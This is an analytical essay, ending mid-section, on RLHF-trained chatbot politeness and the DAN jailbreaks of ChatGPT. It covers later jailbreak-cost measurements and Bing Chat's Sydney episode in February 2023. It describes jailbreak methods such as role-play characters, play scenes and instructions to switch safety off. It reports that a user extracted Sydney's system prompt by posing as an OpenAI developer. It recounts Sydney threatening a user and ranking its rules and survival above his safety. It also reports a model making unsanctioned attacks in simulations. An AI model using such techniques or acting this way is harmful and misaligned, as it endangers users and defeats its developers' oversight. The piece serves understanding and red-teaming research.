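# Bing Chat's Sydney episode, public jailbreaks and the belief that chatbots were under control

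## How chatbots were made polite, and the claim that this created an illusion

Sydney was Microsoft's internal code name for Bing Chat, the chat feature it added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. The name has since come to mean the character Bing Chat showed that month, when it threatened some users and declared love for others. That same winter, ordinary people were getting ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had released in November 2022, to break OpenAI's rules by using prompts known as jailbreaks. The best-known jailbreak had ChatGPT play a character named DAN, short for "Do Anything Now".

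Both failures came during a debate about whether polite chatbots misled the public. ChatGPT was far more polite than the chatbots before it, and some critics thought people would take its good behaviour as a sign that AI was under control. If the critics were right, a chatbot misbehaving so publicly should have helped correct that impression. Whether it did depends partly on what made chatbots polite.

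### From predicting text to answering politely

Every chatbot of this kind starts out as a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. OpenAI wrote in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that this is a different task from safely doing what a user wants. In its example, a user asks GPT-3, the company's 2020 model, to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, and the model outputs a list of further requests to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. The list is a sensible guess about what comes next on a web page, but it is useless as a reply. Fortune (2022) treated this as a commercial problem, since customers were paying for GPT-3 and struggling to get the text they wanted.

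Nastiness has the same origin. The internet contains a lot of abuse, and a good predictor will continue an abusive text with more abuse. Closing the gap between likely text and wanted text is part of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations nobody tested. Those untested situations are the hard part, because developers can only train on situations they have thought of.

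Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the training method behind ChatGPT's politeness in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They applied it to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it reported using the same methods, with slight differences in data collection (OpenAI, 2022).

The process begins with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further to imitate example conversations. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote good answers, and the training set had about 13,000 prompts. For ChatGPT, the trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. After this stage, the most likely continuation of a question is an answer in roughly the tone of the people who wrote the examples.

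The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that human raters score highly. For each prompt, the InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so even a modest 33,000 prompts yielded a lot of data.

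People are too slow to judge every answer that a model produces in training, so the developers train a second model to stand in for them. This reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the reward $r$. It treats the gap between two rewards as the logarithm of the odds that a rater would prefer one answer to the other, which makes the probability of that preference:

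$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If two answers get equal rewards, the reward model predicts that a rater is equally likely to pick either. If answer A's reward is one point higher, the predicted chance that the rater picks A is about 73 percent, and with a two-point lead it is about 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, and the penalty is largest where the model gave a much higher reward to the answer that the rater rejected.

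In the last stage the chatbot trains against the reward model. It receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) nudges the chatbot towards answers that score higher. No person rates these answers. Leaving out an optional term that mixes in some of the original prediction training, the quantity that the chatbot learns to maximise is

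$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, and the fraction compares how probable the answer is under the chatbot in training and under the supervised model it started from. The second term is a charge for drifting away from that starting point, and $\beta$ sets the price. Without some such charge the chatbot can wander off into text that scores well and that no rater would like, because the reward model is only an imitation of the raters and has gaps. Milder versions of this got through anyway. OpenAI traced ChatGPT's long-windedness partly to trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more thorough, and partly to over-optimisation of this kind.

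The politeness is therefore a learned estimate of what a small group of people, working from instructions that OpenAI's researchers wrote, would have liked to read. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, and the reward models predicted their choices about 72 percent of the time. Still, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's in 85 percent of comparisons, and they preferred even the answers of a version less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. The extra training took less than 2 percent of the computing power and data that had gone into the base model, so OpenAI described it as "unlocking" abilities that GPT-3 already had more than teaching new ones. This suggests that InstructGPT could still do most of what the base model could do, pleasant or unpleasant.

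A system prompt is one of two further layers on top of the training. It is a set of hidden instructions, placed before the user's messages, that tells the chatbot who it is and what rules to follow. It works because a language model continues whatever text it receives, and earlier text changes what is likely to come later. Ouyang and colleagues used the same method to compare plain GPT-3 more fairly with InstructGPT. Two of them each spent an hour looking for the best opening text, which they then put before every user's instruction. This cut InstructGPT's share of wins from 85 to 71 percent. But the model receives the system prompt and the user's messages in the same stream of text, so the messages can counteract the prompt.

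The remaining layer is a filter, a separate program that checks text and blocks what it classes as unsafe. OpenAI used one with ChatGPT and expected it to miss some unsafe content and block some harmless content. Such a filter learns to detect violence, hate speech and sexual abuse from examples that people have labelled, a method that TIME magazine said came from social media companies. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation, reported that Kenyan workers had done this labelling for OpenAI. Training, system prompt and filter together make up a chatbot's guardrails.

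The best evidence from before ChatGPT's launch of how deep the training went is a test that Ouyang and colleagues ran on toxic language. When the prompt included an instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic language, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. The training had made the model better at following instructions, including instructions to be toxic. This was partly deliberate, because the training prioritized helpfulness to the user over harmlessness when the two conflicted. Ouyang and colleagues conceded that the models were "neither fully aligned nor fully safe", and in the same year OpenAI called reliable refusal an open research problem.

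OpenAI tried to make ChatGPT refuse inappropriate requests, but acknowledged in the launch post that the model "will sometimes respond to harmful instructions". ChatGPT had learned both to follow instructions and to decline some of them, and the training method did not guarantee which it would do when a user brought the two into conflict.

### Tay, Galactica and ChatGPT

ChatGPT's politeness impressed people partly because earlier chatbots had behaved badly. In March 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot named Tay on Twitter for Americans aged 18 to 24, expecting it to improve through conversation. Within a day it was posting racist messages and denying the Holocaust, and Microsoft took it down. In *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), Microsoft apologised and blamed a "coordinated attack" by some users on a weakness the company had overlooked.

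Galactica, a language model for science from Facebook's parent company, Meta, lasted slightly longer. Its training data included 48 million scientific papers, and Meta offered it for tasks such as summarising research and writing encyclopedia articles. Al-Sibai's *Facebook Takes Down AI That Churns Out Fake Academic Papers* dates its public release to 15 November 2022, and Meta withdrew the demo on the 17th. People mostly complained that it produced plausible nonsense. In The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, researchers who tried it on their own fields reported that it used the right buzzwords but got the details wrong. They also noted the bias and toxic text familiar from other language models.

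ChatGPT followed on 30 November and was not withdrawn. More than a million people signed up in five days. ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023), a note from a technology-policy think tank, gives 57 million users by the end of December. Hu's *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023), a Reuters report, cites an estimate by the bank UBS of 100 million monthly users in January. TikTok had taken about nine months to reach that number and Instagram two and a half years. The UBS figure is based on web-traffic data, not an OpenAI count, but ChatGPT would still have grown faster than both apps unless the estimate was too high by a very large factor.

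Tay and Galactica had guardrails, as ChatGPT did. Microsoft had given Tay "a lot of filtering" and stress-tested it before release. Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch* noted that Galactica had a filter that blocked queries about racism and AIDS. ChatGPT probably differed from them in its training. Tay appeared before anyone had applied RLHF to a language model, and Galactica came across as a fluent scientific authority, whereas ChatGPT came across as a careful assistant.

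Like Galactica, ChatGPT confidently made things up, as OpenAI had admitted in the launch post. A year later, in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica*, Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president for AI research, argued that Galactica had invented less than other models did, and that the trouble was the gap between what people expected and what the research could deliver. Pineau had an interest in defending Meta's model. Still, much the same defect ended Galactica in three days and barely slowed ChatGPT, which suggests that a chatbot's public reception is a poor guide to its reliability.

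### What Marcus said was an illusion

In February 2023, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, criticized ChatGPT's politeness in *Inside the Heart of ChatGPT's Darkness*. He wrote that ChatGPT, unlike Tay and Galactica, had created the illusion that developers were finally getting "toxic spew" under control.

The essay relies on examples that other people had sent to Marcus or posted online. Shira Eisenberg had drawn violent suggestions from ChatGPT while probing it for weaknesses. Shawn Oakley, a software engineer, had spent a month using DAN and other techniques to collect political conspiracy theories and medical misinformation, including vaccine claims that cited nonexistent studies. A profanity-filled jailbreak by Roman Semenov had reached nearly four million views on Twitter. Marcus argued that ChatGPT has no idea of right and wrong and responds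 to the similarity between strings of words, so its guardrails were "only skin deep". OpenAI would patch each hole after the fact, and users would find others.

These examples show that people who went looking for bad output could get it. They do not show how often anyone met it by accident, and Marcus grants that the guardrails held most of the time. The transcripts also can't establish why the guardrails failed, because a model could have some internal representation of harm and still produce harmful text under a clever enough prompt. They do support the more modest claim that the good behaviour was brittle, meaning that it held in ordinary use but failed when conditions changed a little. The toxicity test on InstructGPT is arguably better evidence of brittleness than anything in the essay, because it changed one instruction and measured the effect, though on an earlier model with less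 training in refusal.

Marcus cites no survey of who was under the illusion, but a column by Kevin Roose of the New York Times shows what one admirer of ChatGPT believed in its second week. *The brilliance and weirdness of ChatGPT* (Roose, 2022) praised OpenAI for "commendable steps" against racist and sexist output. It also described users getting round the guardrails by posing a request as a thought experiment, asking for a scene from a play, or simply telling the chatbot to switch its safety features off. Roose thought future releases would "almost certainly close these loopholes". If people who followed the subject were under an illusion, it was probably that the remaining bad behaviour was a list of bugs and that the list was getting shorter. The many millions who had merely tried ChatGPT may have believed something cruder, or had no view at all.

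Marcus's claim is about toxic output. Critics of AI companies often have a stronger claim in mind, that ChatGPT made alignment look solved. The illusion of control, in this sense, is the mistaken belief that a chatbot's politeness shows that its developer can control what it does. Marcus touches on alignment once, when he remarks that we are kidding ourselves if we expect to "align" such systems with finite amounts of data. He is judging the prospects of alignment there, not reporting that anyone thought it was solved. OpenAI had plainly denied in its own publications that it was.

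The two claims need different evidence. A transcript full of profanity is direct evidence against the belief that toxic output is under control. It counts against the belief that developers have AI under control only if one also argues that companies will rely on the same kind of training for systems with much more power to do harm, and that the training will fail there in a similar way. Conversely, a company could in principle remove every slur from its chatbot's output and be no closer to knowing how the system behaves in situations that nobody tested.

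### Christiano's reply to the "false sense of security" objection

AI safety researchers had a similar argument among themselves. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, left at the start of 2021, and is one of many co-authors of the InstructGPT paper. In January 2023, a few weeks before Bing Chat appeared, he published a defence of that work, which addressed the objection that RLHF covers up problems.

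Part of the objection is that removing a model's obvious symptoms makes the underlying fault harder to study, since a model trained to avoid whatever looks bad may still do bad things that look fine. Christiano answered that anyone who wants the symptoms back can train a model without RLHF, or use deliberately weak raters and check the results with stronger ones. He thought RLHF made realistic examples of the worrying failures easier to produce, because a model that learns to please raters may also learn to mislead them.

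The other part of the objection, which is closer to Marcus's argument, is that RLHF lets developers hide problems, so they acquire a "false sense of security" and never fix anything properly. Christiano answered that developers who run into a problem RLHF can fix will just use RLHF later, when it has become easier. He added that without RLHF, they will mostly find a cruder way to hide the same problem. He thought the objection depended on an unreasonably optimistic idea of how superficial problems force people into deep fixes.

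The polish could mislead people even if removing it would not make developers work on the underlying problems. Marcus and Christiano could therefore both be right. The public might have been under an illusion, and a spectacular failure might have broken it, but developers might have responded only by improving the polish.

The reply leaves out that the failures of Tay and Galactica took them off the market, even though they did not force deep fixes either. A delay is useful to people who think that safety research is behind. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, a November 2025 post by the long-time AI safety writer Wei Dai, builds an argument on the value of delay. It divides safety problems into those that company leaders and policymakers can see, and will probably refuse to deploy over, and those that they cannot see. Dai argues that work on the visible problems lets deployment go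 ahead while the hidden ones remain. A commenter on the post who largely agreed was less worried about unfounded confidence as such, so even among people with this outlook, the illusion is not everyone's main concern.

Christiano had also considered delay. He thought it unwise to try to slow AI down by leaving it bad at doing what people want, and he expected that this would lead people to underestimate the technology for longer, with a more abrupt change when they caught up. The disagreement is about whether anyone would use the extra time well, which the evidence from early 2023 can only partly settle.

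### When a failure counts against the illusion

It does not follow from all this that a misbehaving chatbot corrects a false belief. For a public failure to count against the illusion, four things have to be true of it at once:

1. The failure is real. The chatbot did produce the text, and nobody staged, edited or invented it.
2. It reveals something about trained politeness, beyond one company's haste or one badly written system prompt.
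3. People hear of it and draw that inference, when they might have concluded that the users were cruel or that the machine had come alive.
4. The new belief lasts once the company has patched the fault and the news has moved on.

A chain like this is less likely to hold than any single link in it. If each of the four links had a 70 percent chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance of all four holding would be about a quarter.

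Tay's failure showed how a chatbot can break, and it made news around the world. But it could not show anything about RLHF, which no chatbot used yet. Some people drew a lesson from it about other people. BBC's *Tay* said the chatbot had confirmed what everyone already knew, that "people on the internet can be cruel". The affair did not stop an estimated 100 million people from using ChatGPT seven years later.

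The failures of early 2023 were better placed to challenge the belief that chatbots were under control, because they involved the new generation of chatbots and a far larger audience. Later sections test the four links against these failures. They begin with the jailbreaks, which were the easiest to verify because anyone with an account could try the prompt.

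## Public jailbreaks of ChatGPT and what they showed

Within days of ChatGPT's release, people were getting around its rules and sharing their prompts on Reddit and Twitter. One was Walker, a 22-year-old college student who gave reporters only his first name. According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023), he began testing the chatbot's limits almost as soon as a friend told him about it. In December 2022 he posted a prompt on Reddit asking ChatGPT to play DAN, a character without rules.

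Walker spent about an hour on the prompt, Business Insider reported. Other users were already making deliberately "evil" versions of ChatGPT, but he said he meant his to be neutral, partly because the restrictions also blocked material that seemed harmless. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* credits a different Reddit user with the first DAN guide, dated 15 December 2022, so the character's inventor is less certain than the date of its invention.

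In character, ChatGPT blamed the CIA for President Kennedy's assassination and offered thoughts on Hitler that it would normally have declined to give. It predicted the exact minute in December 2045 when AI would escape human control. It also gave gruesome advice about hurting people. Little of this was much use to anyone with bad intentions, but OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to avoid much of it.

Within days, some users found that ChatGPT had begun refusing certain questions, including some about covid-19, even while playing DAN. Users reworded the prompt until it worked again and posted the new versions as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. DAN 5.0 appeared on 4 February 2023 and went viral. Vice reported that DAN 6.0 and a variant called SAM, for "Simple DAN", followed on 7 February.

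OpenAI declined to comment on DAN, so the belief that it was patching each version is based mostly on the pattern users saw. The belief is reasonable, because Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, had told The Washington Post in December that OpenAI was updating the model every week.

By April, jailbreaking had its own website and newsletter. *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) profiled Alex Albert, another 22-year-old student, who collected prompts on a site called Jailbreak Chat and let visitors vote on them. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company encouraged people to push its models' limits and learned from the results, but would warn, suspend or ban users who kept asking for prohibited content. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that "democratized red teaming" was one reason the company released its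 models. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was harder to jailbreak. One role-play prompt that worked on the original ChatGPT model worked on GPT-4 only occasionally. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Metz to expect "sort of a race", in which some jailbreaks would stop working and users would find new ones.

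### Scott Alexander's argument about control

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued that the jailbreaks were evidence that the world's leading AI companies do not know how to control their AIs. He made this argument in December 2022, before most of the DAN versions existed.

Preventing ChatGPT from saying racist things clearly mattered to OpenAI, which had put a great deal of effort into it using RLHF, a method Alexander took to be among the best anyone had. Users got the output anyway. People disagreed about whether it mattered if a chatbot said something racist, but Alexander's argument does not depend on how much harm the output did. People in the field also freely admitted to him that they had no better method ready for the far more capable systems of ten years' time. He concluded that a company does not control its product if it cannot stop the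 product from doing what the company has worked hardest to prevent.

OpenAI had not released details of how quickly its training reduced bad output, so Alexander turned to Redwood Research, an AI safety group that had trained a story-writing model to avoid violence. Redwood had to find and penalise about 6,000 bad responses to halve their frequency. Alexander guessed that another 6,000 might halve it again. If every batch of 6,000 had the same effect, ten batches would cut failures by a factor of about a thousand, but no number of batches would eliminate them. This pattern is only a guess, and Redwood's model was not ChatGPT. But a chatbot with 100 million users will fail regularly even if its failure rate is very low.

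He also saw ChatGPT as a counterexample to the old reassurance that any AI clever enough to cause trouble would be clever enough to know its programmers did not want it to. ChatGPT could explain eloquently why a request was wrong and then carry it out.

Alexander still expected OpenAI to "solve its immediate PR problem". It would collect the public's jailbreaks and train against them until ChatGPT approached the usual standard of computer security, where an intelligence agency or a few obsessives can break in and everyone else uses the product as intended. He thought this standard would be far too low for some later systems. It would be inadequate if a single mistake could be disastrous. It would also be inadequate if the AI could behave well while its developers were watching and badly once they stopped, because they could not find the bad behaviour to train it away.

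The argument moves rather quickly from "OpenAI failed to prevent this" to "OpenAI could not have prevented it". OpenAI could have prevented racist output by building a chatbot that refused every request. But it wanted one that people would use, and it failed to build a chatbot that was both useful and reliably inoffensive.

Alexander partly anticipates this. He notes that penalising unhelpful answers makes false ones more likely, and penalising false answers makes offensive ones more likely, so careless training could cycle a model through the same faults. His conclusion is therefore more accurate if it says that the companies could not control their AIs without giving up much of what made them worth having. That is still a serious limitation for a company with a product to sell.

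### Resisting misuse and being aligned

Another reply is that the guardrails failed but this reveals little about the model. Walker wanted DAN's answers and worked to get them. On this view, a jailbreak shows that protection against misuse by ill-intentioned users is limited, but it doesn't show how the model behaves when nobody is trying to corrupt it.

Developers now make the same distinction. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on preparations for releasing its GPT-6 Astra model, separates the danger of malicious people using the model from the danger of the model taking harmful actions that no user asked for. OpenAI has different safeguards for each.

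The reply is right that the jailbreaks don't support the most alarming part of Alexander's case, that future models will behave well only under observation. Nothing in the jailbreaks suggests that ChatGPT had aims of its own, let alone that it was hiding them. It misbehaved openly and at the user's request, and Alexander himself thought it too dumb to do anything more strategic.

The reply is weaker as a defence of ChatGPT's alignment. Alignment covers what developers intend as well as what users intend, and a jailbroken chatbot does what the user wants against the developer's intentions. The Washington Post described ChatGPT as "more of a people-pleaser than a rule-follower", which fits how OpenAI had prioritised helpfulness when it trained InstructGPT. A jailbreak is evidence that a chatbot lacks a firm disposition to behave well, though it may not reveal a bad one.

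The significance of a jailbreak depends on how much effort it takes. If a model breaks its rules only after weeks of expert work, it will probably follow them in nearly every situation where it is used. A student wrote the DAN prompt in about an hour, and after that other people only had to copy and paste it.

A model can also resist misuse and still be poorly aligned. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about hacking, up from 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Before Astra's release, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran simulations that asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity test, with no attempt to jailbreak it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks, and did so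 more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI had switched off the filters that would normally block such attacks, and the simulations put no real system at risk. OpenAI got the opposite result from simulations designed to tempt a model into attacking the systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists better jailbreak resistance and better alignment as separate improvements. Its figures show the improvement in jailbreak resistance fairly clearly. The improvement in alignment seems to depend on which situations the testers choose, which is a problem because alignment is supposed to hold in untested situations too.

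### What the jailbreaks showed about RLHF

The jailbreaks were evidence against the belief that polite chatbots were under control only if they were real. Screenshots can be faked, but many people got similar results from the same prompts, and anyone with an account could test a new version of DAN while it still worked, sometimes only for a few days. The screenshots were a poor guide to how often a prompt worked, because people tend to post their successes.

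The jailbreaks are also good evidence about trained politeness in general, not only about OpenAI's haste. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with RLHF, so a prompt that got past its guardrails had got past RLHF too. This is unsurprising, because the raters had judged answers to only a limited set of prompts. A model trained this way is likely to refuse a request that resembles one of those prompts, but less likely to refuse the same request when it is set in an unfamiliar story.

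A request to play a character is also an instruction, and RLHF had made ChatGPT better at following instructions. Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, made a related point about next-word prediction when he told The Washington Post, "What makes them great is what makes them vulnerable." A model that can write in almost any voice can also write as someone who ignores OpenAI's rules.

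The jailbreaks therefore show that this training reduced the rate of bad output but did not eliminate it. They also suggest that the training left the model's underlying abilities in place. A short prompt about a character cannot teach a model how to write propaganda, so a model that produces propaganda in response must have been able to write it already. Kevin Liu, a start-up founder who was probing Bing Chat at the time, thought safeguards felt "tacked-on to a system that fundamentally retains its hazardous capabilities". Marcus made much the same point when he called the guardrails skin-deep.

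It is harder to say how much RLHF in particular was to blame, because ChatGPT had also gone through supervised fine-tuning and OpenAI ran a filter alongside it. A successful jailbreak therefore got past several defences at once. The failures of one early model also could not show how far the same approach might improve with more examples and effort. GPT-4 was already an improvement a few months later, and the race Riedl described continued.

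### How hard jailbreaking has become

The best-defended models now take far more effort to jailbreak than ChatGPT did in the days of the DAN prompts. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems. AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak, which works across a range of harmful requests, for every system they tested. The answers they extracted were close in accuracy to those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

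The time needed to jailbreak a model varied widely. An expert took ten minutes to find a publicly known method and use it to get answers about biological misuse from one model. The same task on a model released six months later took more than seven hours, about forty times as long, and required a new method. Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas, and models could often be made to answer other kinds of harmful request much more easily. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some recent models.

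More capable models were not reliably harder to break, though Alexander had heard rumours in 2022 that more intelligent models would keep to their rules a little better. When AISI compared models' general ability with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance ($R^2 = 0.097$). AISI attributed the differences mostly to how much work each company had put into its defences.

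In July 2026, the nonprofit research group FAR.AI estimated these differences in dollars. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, it ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as a method that succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as hacking or biological weapons. For Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's company xAI, finding a method that extracted harmful information in every area tested cost $58, and finding one for hacking alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost under $300.

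Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI tried. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for either model by the same means would cost more than $14,000. It called this "not a certificate of safety", because it had tried only some attacks and its prices assumed a low-effort attacker. For some models, expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

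A more limited attack had already succeeded against Fable 5. The model launched on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes thousands of hours of red teaming before the launch, some of it with the US government and AISI, in which nobody found a universal jailbreak. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it took the model offline for everyone until 1 July.

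The reason, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the model's guardrails and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same, and trained a new filter that blocks the method more than 99 percent of the time. The company had an interest in calling the jailbreak minor, but it also conceded that making any model fully resistant is "probably impossible".

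Jailbreaks differ so much in severity that a count of them means little. Anthropic has since drafted a 0-to-4 scale for hacking-related jailbreaks, on which a jailbreak scores 0 if it gives an attacker nothing beyond the tools already available. Most of what DAN produced would score 0 on a scale like that. The jailbreaks of 2023 posed little danger, but they were important as evidence about the models' training.

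Much of the progress since then has come from outside the models. For example, companies have added more filters. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so some of the extra control made the model less useful. Trained refusals have also improved, but in OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve.

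Good filters can also hide whether a model's training has worked. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026, and some of the versions it received had the outer biological filters switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version without these filters that rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so someone who tested only those could not have known that, for a while, the model's own training contributed very little to the refusals.

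## What Bing Chat did in February 2023 and how Microsoft responded

Bing Chat alarmed people because it seemed to become hostile to users without being asked to, unlike a jailbroken ChatGPT, which misbehaved at a user's request. In some of the famous exchanges users had in fact asked for the behavior, and in others they had not. Some of the exchanges are also much better documented than others.

### The tests in India

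Microsoft was testing a chat feature years before it launched Bing Chat. According to MobileSyrup's *Microsoft has reportedly been testing its Bing AI chatbot “for years”* (2023), Microsoft's director of communications, Caitlin Roulston, said the company began testing the feature, called Sydney, in India in late 2020, using earlier models. Public tests in a few countries followed from 2021.

Mollman (2023) reports in Fortune that a user named Deepa Gupta complained about Sydney on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By Gupta's account, the chatbot "became rude" after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta warned the chatbot that it might be reported, it replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." When Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, it called the idea "futile and desperate".

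Fortune could not authenticate these replies, and Microsoft did not comment on them. Marcus wrote that he first suspected a hoax but then decided it wasn't one. If the forum's date is right, Gupta posted the complaint more than two months before the launch, so it can't be an imitation of the screenshots that circulated in February.

Microsoft does not seem to have noticed early testers' complaints about Sydney. In *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, Matsakis (2023) reported for Semafor that another forum user wanted the bot "removed or fixed completely", and that a support agent replied by asking whether this was a Bing issue. On 19 February Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, tweeted that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that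 his team had missed some cases.

Microsoft may have been watching for wrong answers rather than hostile ones. Jordi Ribas, the vice-president in charge of Bing, told the Associated Press that Microsoft had received OpenAI's technology more than a year earlier and held it back because it was too inaccurate for a search engine. His account, in NBC DFW's *Bing's AI Chatbot Has Insulted People's Looks and Compared Them to Hitler*, does not mention hostile answers.

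### The launch and the leaked rules

Microsoft (2023) announced the new Bing on 7 February as a limited preview for desktop computers, with a waiting list and a plan to reach millions of people within weeks. It said it wanted real-world feedback to improve its models, and it received some almost immediately.

On 8 February Kevin Liu got the chatbot to reveal its system prompt. A day later Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Germany, did the same by claiming to be an OpenAI developer who was "aligning and configuring" the chatbot and needed to see the full "Sydney document". Many people called this prompt injection, though that term is more useful for instructions hidden in something a chatbot reads as data, such as a web page. Von Hagen lied to the chatbot directly, so his prompt was a jailbreak.

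The software developer Simon Willison reproduced the rules in a blog post a week later. In *Bing*, Willison (2023) pointed out that a chatbot could have made up such a document, but that several people had extracted nearly identical text by different methods. Microsoft confirmed that the rules were genuine, according to The Verge's *These are Microsoft’s Bing AI secret rules*, published on 14 February.

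Most of the rules were mundane. The chatbot was to run up to three web searches per turn, avoid breaching copyright in books and songs, and refuse jokes that could hurt a group of people. Its answers were to be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging". It was not to disclose the name Sydney, and if anyone asked for its rules, it was to decline because they were "confidential and permanent". The safety section covered harmful requests from users. Apart from the general instruction to be positive, the rules barely covered how the chatbot should respond when a user criticised it or told it that it was wrong.

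### The argument about the year

The least provoked of the famous exchanges began on 12 February, when a Reddit user called Curious_Evolver asked where the new Avatar film was showing. Bing Chat replied that the film was not out yet, because its release date was 16 December 2022. It also correctly gave the current date as 12 February 2023. When the user pointed out the contradiction, the chatbot insisted that the year was 2022.

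Bing Chat maintained this for the rest of the conversation. When the user's phone showed 2023, the chatbot suggested that the phone might have a virus. It called the user "unreasonable and stubborn" and wrote, "You have not been a good user." Finally, it threatened to end the conversation unless the user apologised, dropped the argument or came back with a better attitude. It provided buttons for the first two options.

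In the excerpts that Willison published, the user does nothing worse than correct a mistake and ask why the chatbot sounds aggressive. The excerpts contain no role-play or requests for anything forbidden. But the only evidence of the exchange is screenshots. Willison thought they were real because they resembled other people's results and the user's Reddit history looked ordinary. The Washington Post was more careful and called the conversation "alleged" in a story that The Day published as *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*.

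The same caution applies to many of the examples in Hubinger (2023), *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, a collection by an AI safety researcher. Hubinger could not be certain that every example was real but was "pretty sure", because they shared quirks, such as heavy repetition, that a human would find hard to fake. This is a decent argument for the collection as a whole but a weaker one for any single screenshot, since a forger who had seen the others could have copied their style with some effort.

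### The threat to von Hagen

On 14 February, after joking with friends about what AIs probably thought of them, von Hagen asked Bing Chat what it knew about him and what its honest opinion of him was. In the version Willison reproduced, he also asked which was more important, protecting its rules from him or not harming him.

The chatbot searched the web, found his tweet about the leaked rules and called him "a potential threat to my integrity and safety". It said its rules were more important than not harming him, though it would not harm him "unless you harm me first". It also threatened to report him to the authorities if he hacked it again.

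Von Hagen had published the chatbot's rules and asked it to choose between those rules and his safety. The most quoted line of the episode was its answer. He had not asked it to play a villain, however, and a search engine's chatbot could have chosen his safety.

The evidence is von Hagen's screenshots and the account he gave reporters. The chatbot's wording differs between publications. Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* (2023) reports a milder reply, in which the chatbot said it did not want to harm him but also did not want to be harmed by him. Tangermann, in *Microsoft’s Bing AI Now Threatening Users Who Provoke It*, quotes another line from the screenshots, in which it said it would probably choose its own survival over his. Von Hagen presumably asked more than once. Language models often word an answer differently each time, so the variation is not a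 sign of forgery, and it suggests that the hostility was not limited to a single response.

These replies could not hurt von Hagen because the chatbot could only search the web and write text. He told Time that he did not feel personally at risk.

### Roose's two hours

That evening Kevin Roose, the New York Times columnist who had admired ChatGPT in December, talked to Bing Chat for more than two hours. Two days later the newspaper published the transcript with his column, *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023), removing only some annotations that contained links. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, discussed the conversation with Roose and did not dispute it. Readers can check what the user did first more thoroughly in this exchange than in any other from that month.

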